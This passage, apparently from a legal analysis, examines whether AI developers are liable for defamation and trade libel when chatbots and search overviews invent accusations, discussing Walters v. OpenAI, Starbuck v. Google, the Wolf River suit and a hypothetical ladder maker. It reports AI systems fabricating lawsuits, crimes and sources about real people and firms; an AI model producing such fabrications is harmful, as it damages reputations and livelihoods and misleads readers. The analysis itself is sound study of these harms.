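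Even Riehl did not disbelieve the output as fully as the result suggests. OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its brief that he at one point suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters, in files closed to the public. But it argued that no reasonable user would have read the output that way and that Walters had never pleaded this theory.

According to Haynes Boone, the ruling does not address cases where many people receive the output, the reader believes it, the plaintiff has notified the developer, or the plaintiff can tie real losses to it. A company's lawsuit would probably involve at least one of these. The decision comes from a single trial court and does not bind courts elsewhere. Delaware's Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google* in July 2026.

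### Whether a warning changes what the answer means

If warnings like OpenAI's are always enough, "this litigation genre is moot," as the law professor Eric Goldman writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. A developer could then avoid defamation liability by adding a warning to the screen.

OpenAI's argument rests on an established rule that courts must give weight to cautionary words. Its brief cites a case in which phrases such as "could" and "we do not know" kept a statement from having a defamatory meaning. Readers can judge from such phrases how sure the writer is of a particular claim. The disclaimer under ChatGPT's text box is the same whether the answer concerns the capital of France or an embezzlement, so it doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt.

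OpenAI also cited *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982), in which a magazine escaped liability for a fantastical short story about a beauty queen. Readers of such a story know it isn't factual, but someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a lawsuit wants facts. A warning about "inaccurate information" implies that the chatbot is supposed to supply facts, even if it sometimes gets them wrong.

Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes a more radical version of the argument, that ChatGPT's output is "probabilistic" and therefore can never really be a statement of fact. But readers see only the finished sentence. In *Libel by Chatbot*, the retired Texas appeals judge John Browning (2026) argues that the question is whether the words could reasonably appear to assert a fact, whatever the defendant calls them. He adds that common knowledge that newspapers make mistakes has never protected them.

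Browning's comparison works less well for a system that is wrong very often, because readers who know this would give less weight to any one answer. But a rule based on that difference would have the odd effect of giving the least accurate products the best defence and reducing developers' protection as their systems improved. In its review of *Walters* a year later, the English media-law blog Inforrm similarly suggests that warnings may count for less as people come to trust AI more.

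Doubt does not prevent harm either. According to Cason, a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". A journalist has a reason to verify, but a shopper who reads that a ladder maker may be keeping deposits can buy from one of five others instead. The shopper may do so even if they think the accusation is only 25% likely to be true, and the firm loses the sale.

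The case for relying on a warning is even weaker when the answer is a search summary. Riehl had opened an account, accepted the terms and typed his questions just above a standing warning. Someone who searches Google for a company's phone number may get an AI Overview without asking for one. Its links make it look researched, and the caution is in small type at the end. Google's claim that its overviews generally avoid hallucinations adds to that impression. The Munich court refused to assume that users would check the links. Many chatbots now search the web too, so their users no longer get two of the strongest hints Riehl had, which were that the chatbot lacked internet access and had an old cutoff date.

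Browning complains that AI companies call their output unreliable when it suits them and at other times boast about their models' scores on bar exams. OpenAI's defence in *Walters* had some of this tension, since the company argued both that no sensible reader would take the output as fact and that it had gone to great lengths to make the output accurate. Both can be true, but a company that advertises its accuracy gives readers a reason to believe the next answer, and a general disclaimer only partly removes that reason.

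A Canadian case provides better evidence of how people react. According to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, confronted the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac with an AI Overview that described him as a sex offender, and cancelled his concert. It later apologized publicly. MacIsaac said that the overview had invented several convictions, including one for luring a child online. He sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million in February 2026 but dropped the suit on July 29, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026). The case produced no ruling on liability, but it shows that an organization may treat an overview as fact and act on it.

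### Who saw the output, and how to prove it

Publication requires only one reader besides the plaintiff. The statement in *Greenmoss* had five, and the one in *Walters* had one. When OpenAI first tried to have *Walters* dismissed, it argued that ChatGPT's output was not published. The court denied that motion in a short order without explaining why, and the later ruling went against Walters on other grounds, so whether such output counts as published is still an open question. Browning considers the publication requirement met as long as a human wrote the text or created the technology that produced it. He points to a telephone directory publisher that had to answer for misprinting a transmission shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

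A statement should count as published even if the user asked for it. A former employer who lies in response to a request for a reference has still published the lie. The prompt can affect the meaning, though. A user who tells a chatbot to invent a scandal about Brindlemark knows that the result is fiction. OpenAI stressed that Riehl "continued to push" after the program replied that it could not open the document, but that affects whether he was entitled to believe the answer, not whether he received it.

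If Brindlemark's owner asks a chatbot about the firm and nobody else sees the answer, there is no publication. Having an employee or lawyer ask may not solve the problem, because courts often treat a plaintiff who arranges a publication as having consented to it. These tests can still help show that the system tends to produce the accusation, which makes it more likely that strangers have seen it.

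A chatbot may give each user a different answer, whereas a printed newspaper leaves copies and has a known circulation. The failed attempts to repeat the Walters output show how quickly a false statement can become impossible to reproduce. In 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT described him as having gone to prison for bribery that he had in fact exposed. Browning reports that Hood dropped the claim partly because of the cost and partly because showing how many people had seen the output would have been hard. A newer version of ChatGPT had also corrected the error.

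The best evidence is usually in the developer's records. In *Walters* the parties knew who the user was and could retrieve his chats. A company that doesn't know who read the accusation would have to ask the court to make the developer search its logs. Judges have ordered disclosure on a very large scale in copyright cases against OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) describes an order to preserve all of ChatGPT's outputs as evidence, and National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million anonymized logs. A search for one company's name would be much narrower, although a firm with a small claim may struggle to pay for the litigation. The firm would also have to get past a motion to dismiss before it could obtain most of this evidence,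 so a screenshot from a customer is valuable at the start.

Others may repeat a false AI statement to a larger audience. MacIsaac argued that Google was liable for the "foreseeable republication" of its overview, according to Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*. Under American law, someone who publishes a falsehood may similarly have to pay for harm from repetitions they could reasonably have expected. If Riehl had printed the story about Walters, he would have faced a claim himself, and OpenAI could have faced a much larger one.

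### True statements about the wrong person

*Battle v. Microsoft*, the suit over a Bing summary that merged information about an aerospace educator and a convicted terrorist, raises the element of identification. Microsoft could have argued that each sentence was true of one of the men, that they spell their first names differently, and that a link led to the terrorist's Wikipedia page. But the summary read as a single biography, and a reader would have had to follow the link to learn that it described two men.

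Older cases support Battle on this point. Browning describes one from Arkansas, in which a newspaper reported the indictment of a lawyer, Eugene Fitzhugh, next to a photograph of another lawyer, J. Michael Fitzhugh. The article was accurate, but the photograph made it appear to be about the wrong man, and the state's supreme court upheld a verdict for J. Michael Fitzhugh. A user's question to an AI can have the same effect as the photograph. If the user asks about a company in one town and the answer describes the conviction of a company with the same name in another, the user will naturally connect the conviction with the first company.

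No court decided whether Battle was right. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland granted Microsoft's request for arbitration. Battle had opened a Microsoft account in 2003, and the account's terms required arbitration of "any claim or controversy" about services including Bing and Copilot, under any legal theory. He clicked to accept the latest update to those terms in October 2023, three months after filing his suit. Battle represented himself and did not substantively answer Microsoft's arguments. When Haynes Boone checked the docket, it did not show whether the arbitration had finished.

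The same terms cover business customers, so a firm that uses Microsoft's consumer services for something unrelated may have given up its right to sue over AI-generated statements that Bing shows the public. The clause excludes disputes over the enforcement of intellectual property rights, so a trademark claim might stay in court.

### The accusation against Brindlemark

Suppose the purchasing manager of a hardware chain asks a chatbot whether Brindlemark Ladders is a reliable supplier. The answer includes an invented claim that the Ohio attorney general sued Brindlemark in 2024 over customers' deposits. The manager cancels an order for 600 ladders and emails Brindlemark a screenshot to explain why.

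Several elements of defamation are easy to establish. The answer names Brindlemark, and the manager is a third party who read it. The answer is a statement of fact because it gives a date, a plaintiff and an allegation. An American court would probably expect Brindlemark to prove the statement false, while a German court would expect the developer to prove it true. In either case, court records and a letter from the attorney general's office should settle whether it is true. Keeping deposits for undelivered goods is also the kind of dishonesty that makes a business unfit for its trade.

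The developer would point to its warning and to *Walters*. Brindlemark could reply that the manager, unlike Riehl, had no inside knowledge and acted on the answer. If the manager had instead phoned Brindlemark, learned the truth and kept the order, the case would look much more like *Walters*.

Brindlemark should not count on presumed damages. A state lawsuit over consumers' money is very likely a matter of public concern, so without proof of actual malice the firm would have to show real harm, such as the profit it lost on the 600 ladders. It would also have to prove that the developer was at fault.

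## Fault: what the AI company knew or should have done

How much fault Brindlemark has to prove depends on whether a court treats it as a private figure or a public one. A private figure normally has to show negligence, meaning the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have, while a public figure has to show actual malice.

Negligence depends on the developer's conduct, so a developer that honestly trusted its system can still be negligent if it skipped a sensible check. Carelessness is not enough for actual malice, which depends on what the developer believed. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a publisher is reckless only if it had serious doubts about the truth of a statement and published it anyway. The plaintiff must also prove actual malice by "clear and convincing" evidence, whereas negligence requires only the ordinary civil standard.

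The lawyer Alan Dershowitz, who was suing CNN, asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the actual malice rule. Masnick (2026), on the blog Techdirt, reports that the Court declined to hear his appeal in mid-2026, though Justice Clarence Thomas again wrote against the rule.

### When a company is a public figure

In *Gertz*, the Supreme Court gave two reasons for requiring public figures to prove more than private individuals. Public figures can usually answer a falsehood through the media, and most have chosen to enter public debate. According to Loeb & Loeb, the *Walters* court applied both reasons to the radio host, who had a large audience and had chosen to comment on gun rights. It held that he was at least a limited-purpose public figure, or a public figure on that topic.

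The Supreme Court has never explained how this test applies to companies, and lower courts differ. In *Snead v. Redland Aggregates* (1993), the Fifth Circuit considered how well the average person in the area knew the company, whether it dealt with the public, and how much press scrutiny it normally received. In *Steaks Unlimited v. Deaner* (1980), the Third Circuit held that a meat seller had become a public figure by advertising a sale heavily in Pittsburgh. The same year, in *Bruno & Stillman v. Globe Newspaper*, the First Circuit held that selling and promoting its boats was not enough to make a boat builder a public figure.

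Brindlemark, with forty employees and no history of controversy, is probably a private figure. An invented lawsuit would not change that, because the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that a defendant cannot create its own defence by making the plaintiff a public figure. But if the press had already covered a real dispute over Brindlemark's deliveries and a chatbot embellished it, the developer would have a much better argument that Brindlemark must prove actual malice.

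Famous companies will usually have to meet the harder standard. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* found that models hallucinated more financial details about more valuable companies. If the same pattern holds for accusations, famous companies may also be the ones most often falsely accused.

The plaintiffs in *Walters* and *Starbuck v. Google* are individuals. The solar company Wolf River Electric's suit against Google, *LTL LED v. Google*, could produce a ruling on how the law applies when the plaintiff is a company. Quinn Emanuel lists the case as a pending test of what happens when readers do not know that an AI statement is a hallucination.

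### Whose knowledge counts

Courts developed these fault rules for publishers whose staff read a statement before publication, but nobody at the developer read the sentence about Brindlemark's deposits before the purchasing manager did. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* describes the resulting defence that no human chose the hallucination, so nobody had the state of mind that actual malice requires. RonNell Andersen Jones, a law professor, told Columbia Journalism Review that courts "will surely find a way to impose liability", but that the challenge will be to shift their attention to the mental state of the people who create AI systems.

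*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which created the actual malice rule, helps developers. The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors, some of which it could have caught by checking news stories in its own files. The Supreme Court held that having those stories on file did not prove that the *Times* knew of the errors. The plaintiff had to prove that the people responsible for the advertisement knew. By the same reasoning, a developer does not know that an accusation is false just because the truth is somewhere in its model's training data.

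An AI company may still be at fault even though no person wrote the false statement. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written at length about AI and defamation, compares developers to bookstores in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy. A bookseller doesn't write the books but can be liable for continuing to sell one after learning that it contains a specific libel. On this view, a court should ask when someone at the company learned of the false statement or should have prevented it.

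### *Starbuck v. Google*

In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of Delaware's Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a defamation suit by Robby Starbuck, the activist who had earlier settled with Meta. She had to consider what Google's staff might have known (Adams, 2026).

Starbuck says he discovered in December 2023 that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 Google combined Bard with Gemini, its newer AI system, and Starbuck complained on X again. Two days later the employee wrote that she had been unable to help him and had submitted her resignation.

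The conservative activist Starbuck is suing Google over 22 AI outputs that he dates between August 14 and October 17, 2025. The Bard statements are only background, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) treats them as the subject of the case. The 22 outputs included invented accusations of sexual assault, an invented criminal record and an invented shooting, and four linked him to the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Google did not argue that any of this was true. Starbuck had sent written complaints on July 31 and August 12, before any of the 22 outputs, and Google's legal department had received them.

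Google argued that the complaint did not allege enough about who had read the outputs, about actual malice or about damages. But in Delaware, a case goes forward if the plaintiff could conceivably win on the facts alleged. Adams called this a test of possibility, whereas federal courts require a claim to be plausible.

Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received the outputs and that two strangers had asked him about things they had learned from Google's AI. He also alleged that the AI had sent false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from the AI. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system that, by his own account, routinely produced falsehoods about him. Adams replied that the system might have tracked its users, counted them correctly and not been manipulated. If so, she could infer that some of those users had received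 the outputs in the complaint.

Adams warned that readership might be hard to prove later, and Starbuck's lawyer said at the hearing that they would eventually need the two strangers' names and testimony. But Starbuck will not have to show that anyone believed the outputs. Under Delaware law, it is enough that a reader would understand them as defamatory. A reader's disbelief, which was one of the facts that defeated Walters's claim, may therefore matter less in Delaware.

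Both sides accepted for the motion that Starbuck was a public figure, so he had to allege actual malice by the people at Google who were responsible for the outputs. This argument centred on the two letters of complaint, but neither side had given the court copies. Adams thought it possible that the letters had identified the same 22 statements and reached the people who police the AI's outputs, and that those people could have acted but did not. This reading was generous, because the letters came more than two months before the output about the shooting and could have covered it only if the AI had been generating that story earlier.

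Google also argued that the letters had gone to lawyers, not to the engineers responsible for the AI. Adams was not convinced that the legal department had no part in policing the outputs, since managing such a system is a team effort. She also gave some weight to the posts on X, because Google had combined Bard with Gemini and the two might share a flaw. She added that the AI had allegedly invented sources for its claims, and that courts have treated fabrication as evidence of actual malice.

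The strangest allegation was that the AI had "admitted" to a deliberately engineered bias against people who disagree politically with Google's executives. Google said that leading prompts must have produced this answer. Adams called the theory "sensational" but let it stand, because nobody fully understood the system's capabilities, and it might conceivably be able to inspect its own design and report on it accurately.

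On damages, Google argued that the case fell under the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, and that Tennessee does not presume harm from defamation. Adams found that emotional distress is enough to show harm under Tennessee law, and that Starbuck had described his fear of an attack on his family. This part of the ruling does little to help companies, because they cannot claim for distress.

Adams made no finding that Starbuck's allegations were true. She also did not decide what effect Google's disclaimers had, because nothing before her showed which users had seen which warning. She did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory either, because Google had assumed for the purposes of the motion that it can.

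A public figure's claim can also go ahead under the stricter federal rule, which requires proof of actual malice. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin in Illinois allowed part of a suit against Google by James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, whom he treated as a limited public figure. Google's AI Overviews allegedly presented Keene as a murderer serving a life sentence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Durkin too put off considering the disclaimer, because the parties disagreed about whether one had appeared.

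### What a chatbot's account of itself is worth

Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), calls the chatbot's supposed admissions "red herrings" and doubts that they are evidence of anything. A language model answers questions about its own design the same way it answers questions about Starbuck, by generating likely text. Unless Google has connected it to the relevant records, it cannot look up how many people saw a statement or what an engineer intended. Even a figure as exact as 2,843,917 does not show that the viewers were counted. If someone keeps asking a chatbot whether its makers are biased, it may also generate a confession just because one fits the conversation.

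The ABA Journal article *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes another Gemini output included in the complaint, one that described "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck. Repeated tests with neutral questions would be far better evidence of such a tendency than this output.

Adams only declined to rule out the chatbot's account before seeing evidence; she did not decide whether it was reliable. Still, her approach could let other plaintiffs in Delaware strengthen a weak complaint by prompting a chatbot to generate a confession. Google's engineers can explain what the system has access to, and its logs may show how many people asked about Starbuck. Volokh finds more promise in the allegation that Google's executives and lawyers knew about the false statements while the AI continued to generate them.

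### Knowing that models make mistakes

Every developer knows that its model sometimes makes things up. The Georgia court held in *Walters* that this knowledge alone does not make releasing the model negligent. Wang and Musser reach the same conclusion in *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, although their clinic at New York University's law school also criticized OpenAI's arguments in a brief in *Walters*. They write that if general awareness were enough to establish negligence, companies could hardly release a language model at all.

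A developer's general awareness that its model makes errors is even weaker as proof of actual malice. The Georgia court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output Riehl received would "probably be false". If 2% of a model's statements about companies are false, its developer has good reason to think that any particular statement is true.

*Gertz* rules out liability without fault on public matters, and Volokh notes that almost all states require negligence even on private ones. Broader liability would therefore require changing the law. A supporter could argue that developers wouldn't have to withdraw their models, only pay for the damage. Justice Byron White once pointed out, in a discussion of the press, that other businesses treat the harm they cause as a cost of doing business. Volokh quotes White in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits,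 the Aggregate Costs of Liability* and thinks one can reasonably argue the same about AI companies.

A company's awareness of errors counts for more when it concerns a particular kind of answer that is usually wrong. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh reports that in many of his tests, most of the quotations a chatbot attributed to real people or sources were incorrect. His tests were informal and involved models from 2023, but a developer whose own measurements showed such a failure rate would have reason to think the next quotation was probably false too. That knowledge would be hard to describe as only a general awareness of error.

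### A safer design that the developer could have used

Wang and Musser propose borrowing from the law on defective products. A plaintiff could prove negligence by showing that another design would have reduced hallucinations without making the product less useful, or that the company failed to monitor the system properly after release. This would be a fairly small step for negligence law. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that influential guidance from 1998 already has judges weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, a test closer to negligence than to strict liability.

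Volokh suggests that a chatbot could check that a quotation exists before presenting it, or leave out quotation marks except in fiction and hypothetical examples. He also suggests that it could check its own accusations. He once asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for American law professors convicted of crimes, and the answer said that a real professor had faced allegations of plagiarism. When he asked for more detail, the chatbot apologized and said there had been no such allegations. Most users would never ask that follow-up question, but the developer could have its software ask it automatically whenever a draft answer accuses someone of misconduct.

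For systems that use retrieval, the Munich court had already named a suitable check: comparing the overview with its source pages. Xu and colleagues did this for 98,020 claims, so it is possible on a large scale. Doing it before an answer appears is harder and would add cost and delay.

The plaintiff would also have to show that the safer design would probably have prevented this error. Brindlemark's expert could ask the chatbot the purchasing manager's question several hundred times, with and without an extra check, and count how often the accusation about deposits appeared. Haynes Boone notes that Walters had no expert report.

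A developer may argue that it already takes more care than its competitors, as OpenAI's expert testified in *Walters*. This evidence is useful, but a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios that would have warned their crews of a storm, even though few tugboat owners supplied radios.

Whether a company considered the risk of defamation also matters. Volokh notes that OpenAI's 100-page technical report on GPT-4 discussed hate speech, self-harm and other dangers at length but mentioned neither defamation nor reputation. He cites a California case in which a manufacturer's failure to consider a particular kind of injury could be used as evidence of defective design.

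The most serious objection, which Volokh raises himself, is that juries would judge such designs poorly. Each side would hire experts, jurors would struggle to tell which were right, and even a developer that won would pay heavily for its defence. Rich companies could bear the cost, but new ones might not find insurance. Developers might protect themselves by making their models less likely to discuss real people, so users would lose accurate information as well. Volokh also worried that an AI could not tell private people from public figures and would therefore soften its answers about politicians too. That concern was stronger in 2023 than it is now, since current models can usually tell the difference.

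He replies that the same complaints apply to design liability in every industry, and that the law has generally accepted those drawbacks because the threat of liability pushes companies to invent safer products. He admits that a car crash is a worse harm than a damaged reputation and calls the question "a hard call". The objection seems strong against a plaintiff who argues that the developer should simply have built a better model, but it is much weaker when the proposed precaution is narrow and inexpensive, such as rechecking an answer that accuses a named company of fraud.

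Courts have not yet adopted a general duty or theory of defect for AI, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2024) says the legal outcome will depend heavily on the technical details of each system.

### Failing to act on a complaint

A complaint to the AI company makes fault easier to prove, because it can show that someone there knew about a particular false statement. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Volokh argues that a developer may be acting with actual malice if it receives notice of a specific falsehood and refuses to act. He proposes a "notice and blocking" system.

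Under his proposal, the person or company concerned tells the developer what is false and why. Someone at the developer does a basic check, such as searching for the article the chatbot cited. If the claim appears to be invented, the developer adds it to a list. A filter then checks new answers against the list before users see them, so the developer does not need to retrain the model. A developer that promptly takes such reasonable steps would not be liable for knowing defamation, but one that ignores the complaint could be.

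Processing complaints costs money, but newspapers have to do something similar. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), a candidate for office offered a newspaper tape recordings that might have cleared him, and nobody at the paper listened to them. The Supreme Court treated this deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice.

Businesses could abuse the system by complaining about true accusations. A ladder maker that had kept its customers' deposits might complain to stop chatbots from mentioning it, and a cautious developer might give in. Volokh therefore would not expect a developer to investigate when the chatbot accurately reports a credible source and the business only disputes that source. The duty would apply mainly when no source exists. The James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank, proposes stricter conditions for treating a developer as the provider of a model's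 statement under Section 230. Among other things, the claimant would have to show actual harm and supply enough context to verify the fabrication, and the developer would be treated as the provider only if it failed to respond within a reasonable time.

### Whether a developer can block every version of a false claim

A language model can express the same accusation in many ways. Suppose the developer uses a filter to block answers in which "Brindlemark" appears near "sued" and "deposits". The filter would miss a sentence saying that the firm took money for ladders and never sent them. It would also block a correct answer saying that nobody has sued Brindlemark over deposits.

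A second language model could do better by judging whether an answer asserts the blocked claim, whatever words it uses. It would still make some mistakes, and it would not stop the chatbot from inventing a different accusation, because blocking one claim doesn't change the model's tendency to guess.

Keene's complaint describes both problems. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that he first complained to Google in May 2025 and that Google privately apologized for an unknown error. He says an overview again stated in June 2026 that he was serving a life sentence without parole, and that overviews in July and September described him as a drug and gun dealer and a former "drug-dealing kingpin". If the life sentence claim did reappear, Google failed to block a claim he had already reported. The later statements are harder for him to use, because Google could know that one accusation was false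 without knowing that another was. The Munich publishers also saw similar claims return after they complained.

Volokh replies that the law would require reasonable steps, not perfect ones. People who trick a chatbot into evading its safeguards know that the result is unreliable. Most of the damage comes from ordinary questions about a person or company, which a developer can test in advance. He would also make the developer prove that effective filtering is impossible. He doubts that a company whose model scores near the top on the bar exam could show that it can't check whether a claim about embezzlement names a particular person. His argument has become stronger as models have improved at comparing the meaning of sentences.

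The developer is also the only one who can do this work. Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026) makes this point about the Munich ruling, in which the publishers did not have to prove fault.

No developer can yet guarantee that its system will never repeat a false claim in some form. It can probably make the claim rare in answers to ordinary questions, and that should be enough for a defence based on reasonable care. A developer that checked the complaint, added a filter and tested it would have a good defence even if one paraphrase of the claim got through. A developer that apologised but left the system unchanged would have a much weaker one.

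Brindlemark should therefore send the developer the manager's screenshot, the question that produced the answer, and the letter from the Ohio attorney general's office confirming that there was no lawsuit. It should use the official complaint form and write to the legal department, because a court may later ask who saw the complaint. The complaint would help if the accusation appeared again, but the manager cancelled the order for 600 ladders before Brindlemark knew about the accusation. To recover that loss, Brindlemark would probably have to prove that the developer's design or monitoring was negligent, unless someone else had already reported the same false claim.

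## Trade libel: false statements about products and proof of lost sales

Defamation law protects Brindlemark against a false report that it kept customers' deposits. It probably does not cover a chatbot's false claim that the hinges on the firm's T6 stepladder crack, because a weak hinge does not imply that the company is dishonest. For such statements, American law offers trade libel, a claim for falsehoods that cause a business financial loss. Courts also call it injurious falsehood, product disparagement or business disparagement.

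### What a business has to prove

The general rule appears in section 623A of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts* (1977). The plaintiff needs all of the following:

- The defendant made a false statement to a third party.
- The defendant intended the statement to cause financial harm, or should have recognized that it was likely to.
- The defendant knew that the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
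- The statement caused special damages, meaning specific money losses that the plaintiff can prove.

Foreseeable harm is the easiest of these to show against an AI developer. In an example from the American Law Institute, someone casually tells friends that the wrong person owns a piece of land, and a buyer who overhears is put off. The speaker can be liable only if they had some reason to expect that a buyer would hear. A developer whose chatbot gives shopping advice has good reason to expect that shoppers will act on it.

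The other elements are mostly harder to prove than their counterparts in defamation:

| | Defamation of a private company | Trade libel |
|---|---|---|
| Type of statement | Harms the company's reputation, for example by accusing it of fraud | Causes financial loss, with or without an insult |
| Falsity | Traditionally the defendant had to prove truth; now the plaintiff often has to prove falsity | The plaintiff always has to prove falsity |
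| Fault | Usually negligence | Knowledge or reckless disregard |
| Harm | Can include damage to reputation, which courts sometimes presume | Proven financial loss only |

States differ over fault. *Restatement* section 623A leaves open whether ill will towards the plaintiff can replace knowledge that the statement was false. The Texas Supreme Court has accepted ill will, according to *Business Disparagement*, a chapter on the state's law. This rule would rarely help against an AI developer, whose staff are unlikely to bear ill will towards the plaintiff. Utah Courts' model jury instructions, *MUJI Injurious Falsehood Instructions* (2018), describe Utah's standard as higher even than actual malice. In *Cromarty v. Prentice Hall, Inc* (1979), the New York Appellate Division treated special damages as a necessary element. The American Law Institute's *Torts* (2026), still in draft, will replace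 this part of the *Restatement* and cover business disparagement.

A single output can support claims for both defamation and trade libel. If the chatbot added that Brindlemark knew about the cracking hinges and sold the ladders anyway, that would be an accusation of fraud. Brindlemark could then sue on both claims, but it could collect only once for each loss.

### Why an AI developer's knowledge is hard to prove

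The American Law Institute illustrates the fault rule with a cigarette company that broadcasts a ranking of the ten most popular songs. The ranking leaves out songs that belong on it, and their publisher loses customers. A reasonably careful check would have revealed the mistake, but the company is not liable because it honestly believed that its research was good enough. A developer whose model makes a false statement about a stepladder is in a similar position. Evidence that the developer skipped an easy check or chose an unsafe design could win a defamation case for a private company, but it would not be enough in a trade libel case.

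Even a human reviewer's mistake may not meet the standard. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), a magazine wrote that the sound of instruments through a Bose loudspeaker tended to "wander about the room". The trial judge found that the sound moved only along the wall and that the reviewer knew this. The Supreme Court still ruled for the magazine because it regarded the wording as the kind of inaccuracy that has to be tolerated in free debate.

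Plaintiffs do better when someone at the defendant company clearly knew the statement was false. In *Brian Wandersee and Advanced Cleaning Technologies, Inc. v. BP*, Missouri's Supreme Court denied BP a new trial in an injurious falsehood case over a theft allegation that BP knew was false.

The older case most like a chatbot error concerned a computerized booking service that American Express ran for hotels. American Express removed the Muehlebach Hotel in Kansas City from the service in May 1973 after the hotel fell behind on its bills. An earlier version of the software had a separate message for removed hotels. The new version lacked it, apparently through an oversight, so operators saw "Not available" and told callers that. Hotel staff made seventeen test calls asking about nights when the hotel had rooms. Operators said the hotel was sold out or booked in nine of the calls, and not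 available in six.

A jury awarded the hotel's owners $25,000 for their losses and $100,000 in punitive damages against each of two American Express companies. The Missouri Court of Appeals ordered a new trial in *Annbar Associates v. American Express Co* (1978) because the instructions had not asked the jury to decide whether the companies knew the message was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. Negligence would not make the companies liable if they had acted in good faith.

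The hotel still had a reasonable argument for the new trial. In 1972 a manager instructed operators to say that a delisted hotel was not being served, so the company understood the difference. The software also gave the same reply for every delisted hotel, so anyone who knew how it worked knew what callers would hear. A language model has no such rule. Its developer may know that it makes mistakes about products without knowing that it will describe the T6's hinges as weak. Brindlemark would probably have to show that somebody had already reported the hinge claim and that the developer had let it continue.

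### Wolf River Electric's lawsuit against Google

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, brought the best-documented American case about a company's lost sales, but it is mainly a defamation case. According to the complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), employees found a Google AI Overview around September 2, 2024, stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company for misleading customers about savings, pressuring them and tricking them into contracts with hidden fees.

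The overview linked to four sources: a *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about hidden fees, a customer review, a 2022 press release from the attorney general, and a local news report on the same lawsuit. None of them reported a lawsuit against Wolf River. The press release named ten parties, all other companies. According to the complaint, neither the press release nor the local news report mentions Wolf River, but the complaint does not make that claim about the *Star Tribune* article. If that article did mention the company, the system may have merged the two stories.

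Other searches produced conflicting versions. One overview dated the lawsuit to 2022 and described it as ongoing, while another said Attorney General Keith Ellison had filed it in March 2024. Ellison did sue four solar lenders that month, but Wolf River does not lend money. A third overview named Wolf River among companies Ellison's office had sued and mentioned consent judgments that returned over $300,000 to consumers. Google's autocomplete also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name. At least one overview included a note calling generative AI "experimental", but users had to click "Show more" to see it.

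According to the complaint, some customers took the advice in the overviews and complained to the attorney general. A Reddit user repeated the accusation in February 2025. The complaint also lists business that Wolf River lost in March 2025:

| Date | Lost business | Price | What the customer said |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Contract for a solar system | $39,680 | Mentioned lawsuits found by Googling the company |
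| March 4 | Proposal for a solar system | $26,400 | Had read online that the attorney general was suing |
| March 5 | Contract for a large solar system | $150,000 | Cited Google's statements, and cancelled even after the chief executive said they were false |
| March 11 | A nonprofit's solar and lighting projects | $174,044 | Cited several lawsuits involving the attorney general's office |

These come to about $390,000. The figures are prices, so the lost profit would be smaller. The evidence is strongest for the $150,000 contract, because that customer cited Google. The nonprofit may have seen an overview too, but the complaint does not quote it as saying so.

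Wolf River's demands were much larger. A letter served with its complaint listed the company's losses for 2024 as $24.7 million, and in June 2025 the company estimated its damages at between $110 million and $210 million. In the complaint, it sought more than $50,000 on each defamation count, the wording Minnesota's rules prescribe for large claims.

The $24.7 million letter determined which court would hear the case. Google moved the case to federal court on June 9, 2025. Defendants from another state may do this when more than $75,000 is at stake, but only within thirty days of receiving a document that reveals the amount. On January 9, 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that the thirty days had started when Google received the letter on March 14, and he sent the case back to state court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026)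 notes that large companies usually prefer federal court, partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing cases more readily. No later ruling in the case has been reported.

### Why Wolf River relied on defamation

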